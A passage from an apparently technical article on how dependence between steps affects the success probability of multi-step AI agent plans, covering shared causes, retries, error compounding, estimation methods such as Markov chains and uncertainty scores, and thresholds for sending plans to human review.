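In an extreme case of snowballing, each of six steps succeeds with probability 0.95 as long as nothing has gone wrong, but after one error every later step fails. The plan succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or 0.735. Each step's marginal probability of success falls from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.735 at step 6, and the product of these six probabilities is only 0.34, less than half the plan's actual probability of success. If every step must succeed, the first error already makes the plan fail, so the later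 errors it causes don't reduce the plan's chance of success any further.

The claim is right if the step probabilities are too high, which can happen because the estimates are overconfident or because the steps were tested in isolation. Suppose a tester hands the agent the right record before testing each invoice step. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9896, and the product is 0.939. The plan's true probability of success is 0.902, because the agent sometimes opens the wrong record, and none of the tests covered that.

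Isolated tests also miss any decline in performance as the context grows. Suppose each step of a six-step plan scores 0.95 in a short test, but in a real run the conditional probability of success drops by 0.01 per step, from 0.95 to 0.90. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.626 instead of 0.735. Measuring the steps in complete runs would correct this error.

Another exception is negative dependence, where success at one step makes failure at another more likely. An agent with a limited number of tool calls might use many of them to read the contract carefully and have too few left to update the ledger. For the invoice plan, the bounds limit this effect to 0.035, but it can be larger in long plans or plans with unreliable steps.

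Dependence also does harm when the plan relies on backups.

### Retries and shared causes

Retrying each failed step once would raise the invoice plan's success probability to 0.985 if the attempts were independent.

In the 4 per cent of runs with the wrong record, every retry uses that same record and fails again. In the other runs, a step fails only if both attempts fail. Each attempt fails with probability 0.0104, so both fail with probability of about 0.0001. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.96 × (1 − 0.0001)⁶, or 0.959. Its failure probability is 0.041, nearly three times the 0.015 calculated by assuming independence.

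The shared cause makes the original plan more likely to succeed than the product of its step success rates suggests, but it makes the plan with retries less likely to succeed than it would be if attempts were independent. In the two-step formula, a correlation of ρ between two events that each have a success rate of 0.95 adds 0.0475ρ to the probability that both succeed, and the same amount to the probability that both fail. The added chance of joint success helps a plan that needs both steps, while the added chance of joint failure makes a retry less useful. With a correlation of just 0.1, the chance that both attempts fail rises from 0.0025 to 0.00725.

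Real retries are often not independent, even without a wrong record. *SWE-agent* (Yang et al., 2024) reports that when its coding agent set out to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a single failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the drop. If the invoice agent eventually recovered from only 57.2 per cent of its failed steps, and nothing else linked the steps, the plan's failure probability would be 0.122 instead of 0.015.

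One possible reason is that the failed attempt stays in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes the problem in small models more to the wording of the failed action than to the error message that follows it. Clearing the whole context would remove the action the model might copy, but also the explanation of what went wrong. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model did 6.1 percentage points better when it started afresh than when it reflected on its failed program. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods did equally well, but reflection used 2.5 times as much output.

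Seeing its mistakes can sometimes help an agent. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a later study, found that a record of a failed move made models less likely to repeat a mistake they were already inclined to make, though they still repeated it often. The record increased repetition mainly for moves they would not otherwise have chosen. The study did not test whether this difference also holds for tool calls, so an operator should measure the success rate of retries separately from that of first attempts.

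### Mixing easy and hard plans

Plans that differ in difficulty can create dependence even if the steps within each plan are independent. Suppose a company's agent carries out ten-step plans. In half of them each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and in the other half with probability 0.91. The average is 0.95, so the product estimate is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599. The true success rate is the average of the two groups:

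(0.99¹⁰ + 0.91¹⁰)/2 = (0.904 + 0.389)/2 = 0.647

If the first step succeeds, the plan is more likely to be an easy one, so the second step is more likely to succeed too. The correlation between any two steps is only about 0.034, but the overall success rate is almost 0.05 higher than the product of the steps' individual success rates.

Correcting the overall success rate from 0.599 to 0.647 would not help approval decisions much, because easy plans have a success probability of 0.904 and hard ones 0.389. If plans with a failure probability above 0.20 need review, either overall rate would send every plan to a reviewer, while separate rates would let the easy plans run and hold the hard ones. If the operator can tell the groups apart before execution, multiplying the step success rates works within each group.

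### Measurements on household tasks

Lin and colleagues also measured dependence in their household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent moves around a house and handles objects. The two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each played 134 games several times, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The analysis covers 512 runs for Qwen and 416 for Llama. Repeating each game let them separate dependence between steps from differences in difficulty between games.

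The simulation includes a hand-written planner that can estimate the shortest remaining route to the goal from any state, so the researchers could label every step automatically. They used three definitions of a correct step. The table gives the prefix coupling within games for each definition, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
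| it doesn't take the agent further from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the action is admissible in the simulation | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The coupling was clearly positive under the two stricter definitions of a successful step. Under the most lenient one, where almost every step counts as correct, it was weak for Qwen and uncertain for Llama. An operator can therefore change the measured dependence by changing the definition, without changing the agent. Differences in difficulty between games also contributed to the coupling. Under the lenient definition, Qwen's coupling was 0.079 across all games but only 0.035 within games.

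Even under the lenient definition, the product of Qwen's marginal step probabilities underestimated its chance of avoiding a wrong step, as positive coupling predicts. For the first 20 steps, the product was 0.490, while the observed chance was 0.622. For all 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the observed chance was 0.274.

These figures measure error-free steps, not completed tasks. Qwen completed 51.4 per cent of its tasks. The figures also seem to cover only runs that lasted long enough, because 311 of the 512 Qwen runs (61 per cent) contained no wrong step. Successful runs ended early, so most runs that lasted all 50 steps were failures.

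The experiment also tested whether an agent can recover from an error. After the first wrong step, the remaining route to the goal returned to its earlier length in 60 per cent of the affected Qwen runs and 63 per cent of the Llama runs. Yet only 10 per cent and 8 per cent of those runs completed the task. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the step limit, because the agents often undid the error's effect but used up the steps they needed to finish. Success also depended on when the first error occurred. When it came early, the success rate was about 3 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

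By comparison, the reported totals imply that about 78 per cent of the Qwen runs without a wrong step succeeded. Difficulty probably explains part of this difference, since hard games produce both more errors and more failures. The runs also contradict the assumption that a plan succeeds exactly when every step does, because some recovered from a wrong step and others failed without one when the agent ran out of time.

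The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. All the measurements come from one simulated benchmark and two fairly small models, and the labels depend on the planner's definition of progress. The Llama results also exclude 3 of 16 batches, which the researchers abandoned when the planner took too long. A company's own agent may show much stronger or weaker dependence.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

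*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model was given one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test.

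The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs got longer.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long contexts, but models with more than 200 billion parameters still did worse when their history contained errors.

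If a plan needs every step to succeed, a decline in accuracy with a correct history lowers the conditional step probabilities and therefore the plan's chance of success. Self-conditioning doesn't change that chance, because it begins only after an error, when the plan has already failed. But it lowers the marginal step probabilities, so their product underestimates the plan's chance of success. If the agent can repair its mistakes, self-conditioning does make the plan less likely to succeed, because it makes a second error more likely while the agent is trying to recover.

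Sinha and colleagues did not find self-conditioning in the thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. In non-thinking models, removing the history reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their answers did not remove it completely.

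Later studies support the general finding but show that it depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes a counter to write down and increase by one at every step. The models kept the counter correct in cases where the running total of Sinha and colleagues had failed, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. Inserting blocks of text into the context reduced accuracy on the counter far more than on the models' other work at each step. A step's success rate can therefore depend on whether it uses information from earlier steps.

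*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers in the context can mislead even models that usually solve the problem. The study compared each model's accuracy on the same problems with and without the errors. The two were strongly correlated for Gemini-2.5-Pro (rank correlation 0.73), but for GPT-4.1 the correlation was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. A good result in an isolated test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model like GPT-4.1 will do after a mistake.

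### Do errors compound exponentially?

The product formula is also central to a dispute about whether language models can produce long, correct outputs. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens has the same poor odds as the missile with a hundred parts, and the probability that the whole text is correct shrinks towards zero as it gets longer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known version of this argument.

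*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that if N steps fail independently with probability ε, the chance that all are right is at most e^(−εN). The mathematics is not in doubt, but there is disagreement about whether the assumptions describe real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the product formula's two assumptions, independent errors and no repair, along with a constant error rate.

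Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to show that raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point can make the achievable task ten times as long. A model with step accuracy p has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is 69 steps at an accuracy of 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. But their experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

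*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes that every token has the same error rate. It argues that most errors occur at a few key tokens and that context makes the others easy to predict. Uneven error rates alone have little effect on the chance that the whole text is correct, though. If 10 of 100 tokens have an error rate of 5 per cent and the other 90 have a rate of 0.1 per cent, the text is correct with probability 0.547, compared with 0.553 if every token had the average rate. Long texts are much more reliable than a uniform rate predicts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes instead that a model corrects small errors until the task reaches a certain complexity, after which accuracy drops quickly. The paper reports at least one case that did not fit its assumptions.

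Recovery changes the result more. Miranda suggests comparing the exponential formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step, but he reports no results. To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent goes off track with probability 0.05 per step and, once off track, returns with probability 0.5 per step. After 100 steps it is on track with probability 0.91, compared with 0.006 if it could never return.

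The evidence on recovery from errors is mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step computation helps, but less often on a test of logical pattern-matching. In the household tasks, agents often repaired the damage but still ran out of steps.

Actions that an agent can't undo bring the exponential decay back, though at a slower rate. If one in ten errors in the two-state example is permanent, the probability of being on track after 100 steps is 0.58 instead of 0.91, and it keeps falling towards zero with more steps. In the invoice plan, a refund to the wrong account may be permanent.

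## Estimating plan success without assuming independence

An operator who doubts the product estimate can use other methods. Some need only the step success rates and one or two counts from the log, while others need hundreds of complete runs or access to the language model's internal probabilities.

### Reporting a range

The step success rates alone put the invoice plan's failure probability between 0.05 and 0.30, whatever the dependence between steps. If the approval threshold is 0.35, the plan can run, and if it is 0.04, the plan must wait for human approval. If the threshold is 0.20, the failure probability could be above or below it, so the operator must either assume the worst case and hold the plan, or find out more.

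Counting how often pairs of steps fail together can narrow the range a lot. The plan fails if step 1 fails, or if step 1 succeeds and a later step fails. Adding up these possibilities gives an upper limit:

plan failure probability ≤ q₁ + (q₂ − q₁₂) + … + (qₙ − q₁ₙ)

Here qₖ is the failure rate of step k, and q₁ₖ is the share of runs in which steps 1 and k both fail. Suppose again that the agent opens the wrong record in 4 per cent of runs. Steps 1 and k then both fail in about 0.0401 of runs, almost always because of the wrong record. The upper limit on the plan's failure rate is 0.05 + 5 × 0.0099, or just under 0.10. The lower limit is 0.06, the share of runs in which step 1 or step 2 fails. The true rate, 0.098, is near the top of this range. The whole range is below 0.20, so the plan can run.

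This takes only five counts, but each one requires runs in which somebody has labelled both steps. Any step can replace step 1 in the formula, and the limit is lowest when using the step whose failures overlap most with the other steps' failures.

### Adding a term for the shared cause

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. A shared power supply can make that chance much higher, because losing it stops both pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Their simplest correction, the beta-factor model, assumes that some share of each component's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest affect only that component.

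For a plan, let c be the probability that the shared cause occurs. A step succeeds only if the cause is absent and nothing else goes wrong. Multiplying n step success rates therefore counts the absence of the cause n times, when it should count once. Dividing by the surplus corrects this:

plan success probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

For the invoice plan with a wrong record in 4 per cent of runs, this is 0.735/0.96⁵, or 0.902, which matches the direct calculation. Beta is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The table shows how the plan's failure probability changes with beta when every step's success rate stays at 0.95.

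| Share of each step's failures due to the shared cause | Plan failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.265 |
| 0.2 | 0.227 |
| 0.4 | 0.187 |
| 0.6 | 0.144 |
| 0.8 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.050 |

The failure probability drops below 0.20 once beta exceeds about 0.34. An operator with a 0.20 threshold therefore needs only good evidence that the shared cause accounts for more than a third of the failures, not a precise value for beta.

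The probability of a known cause is often easy to estimate. To find out how often the agent opens the wrong record, a reviewer only has to compare the customer number in each run with the one in the complaint. In 200 runs, the reviewer would expect about eight mismatches. If the cause is unknown, runs in which every step fails are a good place to look for it, since six independent failures would coincide only about once in 64 million runs.

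A plan can have several shared causes of failure, and some may affect only a few steps. If the causes occur independently, the product is divided by (1 − c)ᵐ⁻¹ for each one, where c is the cause's probability and m is the number of steps it affects. Suppose the accounting password has also expired in 0.5 per cent of runs, which makes steps 4 and 5 fail. The plan's success probability is then 0.902/0.995, or about 0.906.

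The step success rates also provide a check on these estimates. If someone estimated that the password had expired in 2 per cent of runs, the expired password and the wrong record would together make steps 4 and 5 fail in at least 5.9 per cent of runs. In the log, those steps fail in only 5 per cent, so one of the estimates must be wrong.

The formula assumes that the cause always makes the affected steps fail. A contract with many amendments only makes failure more likely at several steps, so the operator can instead take a weighted average over simple and amended contracts, as in the earlier mix of easy and hard plans. The model also leaves out any cause that nobody has noticed.

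### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that a plan succeeds under any kind of dependence. But when an operator estimates them from runs of the whole plan, the product is just the share of runs in which every step succeeded, which the operator could have counted directly. Of 1,000 runs of the invoice plan, about 950 are free of errors after step 1, 940 after step 2, 930 after step 3, and so on down to 902 after step 6. The estimated conditional probabilities are 950/1,000, 940/950, 930/940, and so on, and their product is 902/1,000 because the intermediate numbers cancel.

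The method does add something when some runs end early for unrelated reasons. Suppose a clerk used to issue the refunds by hand, so 800 runs ended after step 3, and another 200 runs went through all six steps. All 1,000 runs provide evidence about the first three steps, and 930 of them are free of errors at that point. Of the 200 full runs, 186 are error-free after step 3 and 180 at the end. The estimate is:

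930/1,000 × 180/186 = 0.90

The full runs alone also give 180/200, or 0.90, but with a margin of error of about 0.042. Including the shorter runs reduces the margin to about 0.028. Medical statisticians use the same calculation when some patients leave a trial early. It is valid only if the runs that ended early were otherwise typical. If the clerk took over only the difficult cases, the remaining runs would make the agent look too reliable.

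The method has little data for the late steps of long plans. In the earlier example, where each step has a conditional success probability of 0.90, 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the first step's rate to within about 0.02. Only 135 of those runs reach step 20 without an error, which widens the margin to about 0.05, and only about six reach step 50. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by plan length, with the number of runs for each length, so that good estimates for the many early steps don't obscure poor ones for the late steps.

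Restarting the agent from saved states can provide more data for the late steps. An engineer could save 50 error-free states just before step 20 and continue each one ten times. These 500 attempts at the step are less informative than 500 separate runs because they have only 50 starting points. Lin and colleagues suggest that if an operator has many labelled runs of a long plan, it may be better to fit a model of whole-run success directly.

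We can also use conditional probabilities to update the estimate during a run. After three successful steps, the invoice plan's failure probability is only 1 − 0.9896³, or 0.031. But someone has to verify that those steps actually succeeded, because a run with the wrong record can look normal up to that point.

### Simulating a dependency graph

If a plan has checks, retries or branches, an engineer can draw a small dependency graph and simulate it. The graph has a node for each fact or step, and an arrow from each node to the nodes it affects. For the invoice plan, arrows lead from "right record open" to all six steps. Each node has a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

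Suppose the company adds a check that compares the customer number in the record with the one in the complaint. The check catches three quarters of wrong records, and the agent then always finds the right one. A program can simulate a run like this:

1. Choose at random whether the agent opens the right record, with probability 0.96.
2. If the record is wrong, choose whether the check catches it, with probability 0.75.
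3. If the record is still wrong, count the run as a failure.
4. Otherwise, choose success or failure for each step, with a failure probability of 0.0104.
5. Count the run as a success if all six steps succeed.

About 7 per cent of the simulated runs fail. This example is simple enough to confirm by hand. The wrong record now remains in only 1 per cent of runs, so the success probability is 0.99 × 0.9896⁶, or 0.930. Simulation is useful when the formula would be too complicated, for example if the agent may make only two retries in the whole plan. It needs no calls to the language model, so 10,000 simulated runs take very little compute, and they give a result to within about 0.005.

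That margin covers only the randomness of the simulation. The inputs may be much less certain, so the engineer should vary them. If the check caught only half of the wrong records, the failure probability would be 0.080, and if it caught 90 per cent, it would be 0.065. The plan would stay below a failure threshold of 0.20 either way, but the agent would use the wrong customer's record in 2 per cent of runs at the lower catch rate and 0.4 per cent at the higher. A simulation can count these runs separately from harmless failures.

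The main drawback is how much of the engineer's time the method takes. A step with three possible causes, each present or absent, needs up to eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a step with six causes needs up to 64. Many combinations will be too rare to appear in the log, so someone has to guess those probabilities. The method is best for a fixed procedure whose dependencies people understand well, and is a poor choice for an agent that invents a new plan for every task.

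### Fitting a Markov chain to logged runs

The plans considered so far have a fixed number of steps, but many agents go back, try something else and carry on until they finish or give up. A Markov chain can describe this behaviour. It consists of a few states and the probabilities of moving between them at each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. The absorbing states, which a run never leaves, are success and failure.

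Suppose an agent is either working normally or confused. The table gives the probability of each move.

| Current state | Working next | Confused next | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Confused | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

Let W be the probability that a run eventually succeeds if the agent is working now, and C the same probability if it is confused. Each one equals the average of the success probabilities after the next step:

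W = 0.75W + 0.05C + 0.20

C = 0.30W + 0.50C

The second equation gives C = 0.6W. Substituting this into the first gives W = 0.78W + 0.20, so W = 0.20/0.22 = 0.909 and C = 0.545. A run that has become confused therefore still has a better than even chance of success, whereas the product formula would treat it as a failure.

For a chain with more states, a computer solves the same equations in matrix form:

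success probabilities = (I − Q)⁻¹ R

Q contains the probabilities of moving between the non-absorbing states, R contains the probabilities of moving from each of these states to success, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix gives the expected number of steps in each state. In the example, a run that starts in the working state averages 4.55 steps there and 0.45 steps confused. Each working step has a 0.20 chance of finishing the task, so the probability of success is again 4.55 × 0.20, or about 0.909.

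The chain can also predict the effect of a step limit. A limit of ten steps lowers the success probability from 0.909 to 0.817, and a limit of five lowers it to 0.627. The chain can also be used to compare possible improvements. Halving the chance of becoming confused, so that the agent keeps working instead, raises the success probability to 0.952. Halving the chance that a confused agent fails, so that it recovers more often, has exactly the same effect.

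The mathematics dates from a 1960 book by Kemeny and Snell, and Cheung used it for software reliability in 1980. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies it to agents with a program called TraceToChain, which works out the states and their probabilities from logged runs. The program describes each step by features such as the tool, an error code and whether the step was a retry. It then groups similar steps into states and counts the moves between them.

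A short log may not include every possible move, so TraceToChain adds one to every count. If none of 20 steps in the confused state led to failure, the estimated failure probability is 1/24, or 0.042, instead of zero. The program also gives an uncertainty range for each probability.

Two tests check whether a chain fits the log. One compares the predicted and observed number of steps before success. The other checks whether the previous state helps predict the next state even when the current state is known. If it does, the chain has too little memory. An operator should use the chain only if it passes both tests.

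A simulation in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows that the second test, the memory test, is essential. The simulation included 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. The test of success times rejected none of the chains fitted to these runs, while the memory test rejected all 15. Both tests accepted the chains fitted to 30 sets of runs that did come from a simple Markov chain.

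The main validation used 400 simulated runs of each of seven agent designs. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within any given number of steps, up to 50. The largest error for any design was 0.053, and the median was 0.048.

These results came from runs simulated with Markov chains, which were guaranteed to satisfy the method's central assumption, so they don't show that the method works for real agents. The paper leaves tests on two benchmarks, SWE-bench for software repair and τ-bench for customer service, to future work because the steps in their logs still need consistent descriptions. The success probabilities it gives for named designs, such as 0.45 for Toolformer and 0.06 for ReAct, are only meant to illustrate the method.

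An invoice agent's states would need to record whether the refund has gone out, because an error can be harmless before the refund but permanent after it. If a single "working" state covers both periods, the chain will allow recoveries that are impossible.

Differences in task difficulty can also make the chain's estimates inaccurate, and the operator can detect these differences by running the same tasks more than once. The earlier mix of easy and hard plans had an average success probability of 0.647. If all the plans were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed with probability 0.647², or 0.418, but the actual figure is 0.485. When such a gap appears, the operator should fit separate chains for easy and hard tasks.

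### Estimating the success of the whole run

An operator can also ignore the steps and count how many complete runs reached the goal. This method needs only one label per run, accounts for any dependence between steps and any repair of earlier errors, and doesn't assume that every step must succeed. If 180 of 200 runs succeeded, the estimated failure probability is 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.15. This may be enough for a plan that a company runs every day.

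But the count gives easy and hard cases the same score, and it provides no estimate for a new kind of plan. An operator can instead score each plan with a statistical model fitted to past runs, using information available before execution, such as the tools in the plan, the type of contract and the agent's stated confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues fitted such a model to their question chains using confidence alone, and it removed most of the error in the product.

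Other methods combine signals from the run itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to combine step confidences: taking the last, the lowest or the average. Suppose an agent's confidence is 0.60 for reading the contract and 0.95 for each of the other five invoice steps. The last confidence is 0.95, the lowest is 0.60 and the average is 0.89, while the product is 0.46. The doubtful step has no effect on the last value and lowers the average by only 0.06.

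#### SAUP

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted average that emphasises the worst steps. They measure the uncertainty Uᵢ of each step from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. They then multiply it by a weight Wᵢ, which is larger if the run seems to be going wrong, and combine the N steps:

U = √((W₁²U₁² + … + W_N²U_N²)/N)

If five steps each have an uncertainty of 0.1 and a sixth has 0.7, their ordinary average is 0.2, but this formula gives 0.3 with equal weights. Doubling the weight of the uncertain step raises the result to 0.58.

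The weights come from two comparisons of text. One measures how far the agent's work has moved from the original question, and the other measures how poorly a tool's response matches the action that produced it. The most elaborate version uses these comparisons in a hidden Markov model to estimate whether the run is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. Training this model requires people to label the steps of past runs.

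Zhao and colleagues tested how well the score separated right from wrong answers on three question-answering benchmarks. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, SAUP scored 0.787 with the smaller Llama 3 model, while the best method that ignored earlier steps scored 0.599.

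The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, SAUP scored 0.778 and the best of those simpler methods scored 0.772. The same formula with equal weights scored 0.782, so an operator should test equal weights before paying people to label steps.

#### UProp

UProp, a method by Duan and colleagues, measures how much uncertainty each step inherits from earlier decisions. At every step, it samples ten possible decisions, picks one at random and continues until the run ends. It repeats this process ten times. Later steps inherit little uncertainty from an early step if its ten candidates are nearly identical, and more if they differ widely, because the agent could then easily have taken another path.

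The program adds the uncertainty each step inherits from earlier steps to that step's own uncertainty, and adjusts the total for the length of the run. On tasks in a Linux operating system, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best competing method. On StrategyQA, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty reduced the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, which suggests that dependence between steps contains useful information.

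This gain is modest for the work it requires. With the standard settings, a six-step plan needs about 600 sampled decisions and ten runs through the environment. The theory also assumes that the agent's decisions completely determine how its tools respond, which isn't true of a payment service that sometimes times out.

#### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

SAUP and UProp produce scores that an operator still has to calibrate into probabilities. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate the success probability directly with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It summarises the model's word probabilities over a whole run in 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a success probability,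 and one version of the method keeps only the most useful numbers.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this smaller version had a calibration error of 0.102, compared with 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.136 for average word probabilities after a standard correction. Its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.643 for those corrected averages. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its calibration error was 0.068, hardly better than the 0.071 for corrected word probabilities from the last step.

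The method can learn from a few hundred labelled runs, but the trained model doesn't always work on other tasks. A model trained on SimpleQA had a calibration error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, lower than the 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA its error was 0.304, three times that of a model trained on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which requires planning and tools. It had a lower calibration error than a version trained on GAIA, 0.118 against 0.142, but was worse at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

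#### Which methods work before execution

None of the three methods can score a plan from its text alone. SAUP needs the tools' responses, and Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs the word probabilities from a finished run. UProp needs sampled runs, so it can score a plan in advance only if the company has a safe copy of the environment. The other two methods could score a trial run in that copy, but the real run might go differently.

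Without such a copy, the agent could stop after the steps that change nothing, such as finding the record, reading the contract and computing the refund. The operator could then score the partial run before the agent issues the refund. The scoring model would need to be trained on partial runs, because one trained on finished runs relies partly on how they ended.

### Designing plans for which the product is more accurate

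An operator can change the agent so that its steps depend less on each other, instead of changing the calculation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the product of the steps' success probabilities may be a useful approximation for short runs and for systems that isolate contexts or verify steps independently.

Less dependence doesn't always make a plan more reliable, though. If every invoice step searched for the customer's record separately, with the same risk of error each time, the failures would be independent, and multiplying the steps' success probabilities would give the plan's exact chance of success. But the plan's failure probability would rise from 0.098 to 0.265, because the agent would have six chances to open the wrong record instead of one. It is better to remove the shared cause of failure than to repeat it in separate steps.

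**Separate contexts.** The operator can start each step in a new context and pass on only the necessary facts, such as the customer number and the refund amount. A false assumption in the agent's earlier reasoning then can't influence later steps unless it has affected one of those facts. In the mathematics chains of Lin and colleagues, separate contexts made the product of the actual success rates a more accurate estimate of chain success, but they did not make more chains succeed. A wrong customer number would still pass from step to step, and a new context may leave out details that a later step needs.

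**Independent checks.** A check between steps can stop an error before it spreads. The check on the customer number reduces the invoice plan's failure probability from 0.098 to 0.070. It also raises each step's success rate to about 0.980, which brings the product estimate of the failure probability to 0.116. The gap between the product estimate and the plan's failure probability therefore shrinks from 0.167 to 0.046. The check works because it uses a separate source, the complaint.

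**Fewer steps.** Combining two steps helps only if it removes an opportunity for error. If ordinary software updates the ledger whenever it issues a refund, the agent can no longer get one right and the other wrong. Going from six steps to five, each with a success rate of 0.95, lowers the product estimate of the failure probability from 0.265 to 0.226. If the risk of a wrong record stays at 4 per cent, the true probability falls from 0.098 to 0.089. If the agent still has to write both entries itself, counting them as one step doesn't reduce the risk, because the combined step has a lower success rate.

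**Small steps with voting.** The opposite approach divides the task into very small steps, has the model attempt each one several times and keeps the majority answer. Answers to smaller steps are easier to compare, but there are more steps, so voting has to prevent more errors than the extra steps add. The table shows the invoice plan's failure probability with voting at every step. It assumes the votes are independent, except that when two customers have the same name, every vote is for the same wrong record.

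| | One attempt | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.265 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Wrong record in 4 per cent of runs | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Going from three votes to five removes most of the remaining risk if failures are independent, but almost none of it with the shared cause, because the failure probability cannot fall below 0.04. More votes are therefore worth adding only after the operator has dealt with the shared causes. As with other repeated samples, the agent should propose the action but not execute it until the vote is over.

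Duan and colleagues tried a related approach in which the agent produces ten answers and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty. This raised success rates on the Linux tasks, but it has the same weakness if all ten answers are based on the same error.

### Choosing a method

An operator should start with the cheapest method that can settle the decision and collect more data only if the answer could change it.

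| Method | Data it needs | Main drawback | Can it score a plan before execution? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range from step rates | Step success rates | Often too wide | Yes | First look at a short plan |
| Range from pairs of steps | How often one chosen step fails together with each of the others | Needs labels for both steps in the same run | Yes | Plans in which most steps depend on one |
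| Shared-cause term | Step success rates and the frequency of each cause | Misses unknown causes | Yes | Plans that rely on one record or password |
| Conditional probabilities | Labels for every step | Few error-free runs late in long plans | Yes | Short plans, especially with some incomplete runs |
| Dependency graph | A probability for each dependency | Takes an engineer's time and some guesses | Yes | Fixed procedures with checks or retries |
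| Markov chain | Logged runs with step details and outcomes | Depends on the choice of states; TraceToChain lacks a test on real agents | Yes, for familiar tasks | Agents that go back and recover |
| Count of successful runs | Final outcomes of similar runs | Same score for easy and hard cases | Yes | Routine plans |
| Statistical model of plan features | Past plans and their final outcomes | Needs refitting when the agent changes | Yes | Varied plans with a good log |
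| SAUP | Word probabilities and tool responses; step labels for the learned version | Score needs calibration | No | Checking finished runs |
| UProp | Many sampled runs with word probabilities | Expensive, and the score needs calibration | Only with a copy of the environment | Important plans that the agent can rehearse |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Word probabilities and outcomes for a few hundred runs | May not work for other tasks | No | Checking finished runs of a familiar kind |

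## Setting the threshold for human approval

An operator needs both a failure probability and a threshold to decide whether a plan should wait for a person. The threshold in the invoice examples has mostly been 0.20, with no justification, but an operator can calculate one from what failures and reviews cost.

### The threshold with a perfect reviewer

Let U be the plan's failure probability, L the cost of a failure that nobody stops, and c the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer stops every failing plan and approves every good one. Without a review, the plan costs U × L on average. With a review, it costs c, whatever U is. Review therefore pays when:

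U > c / L

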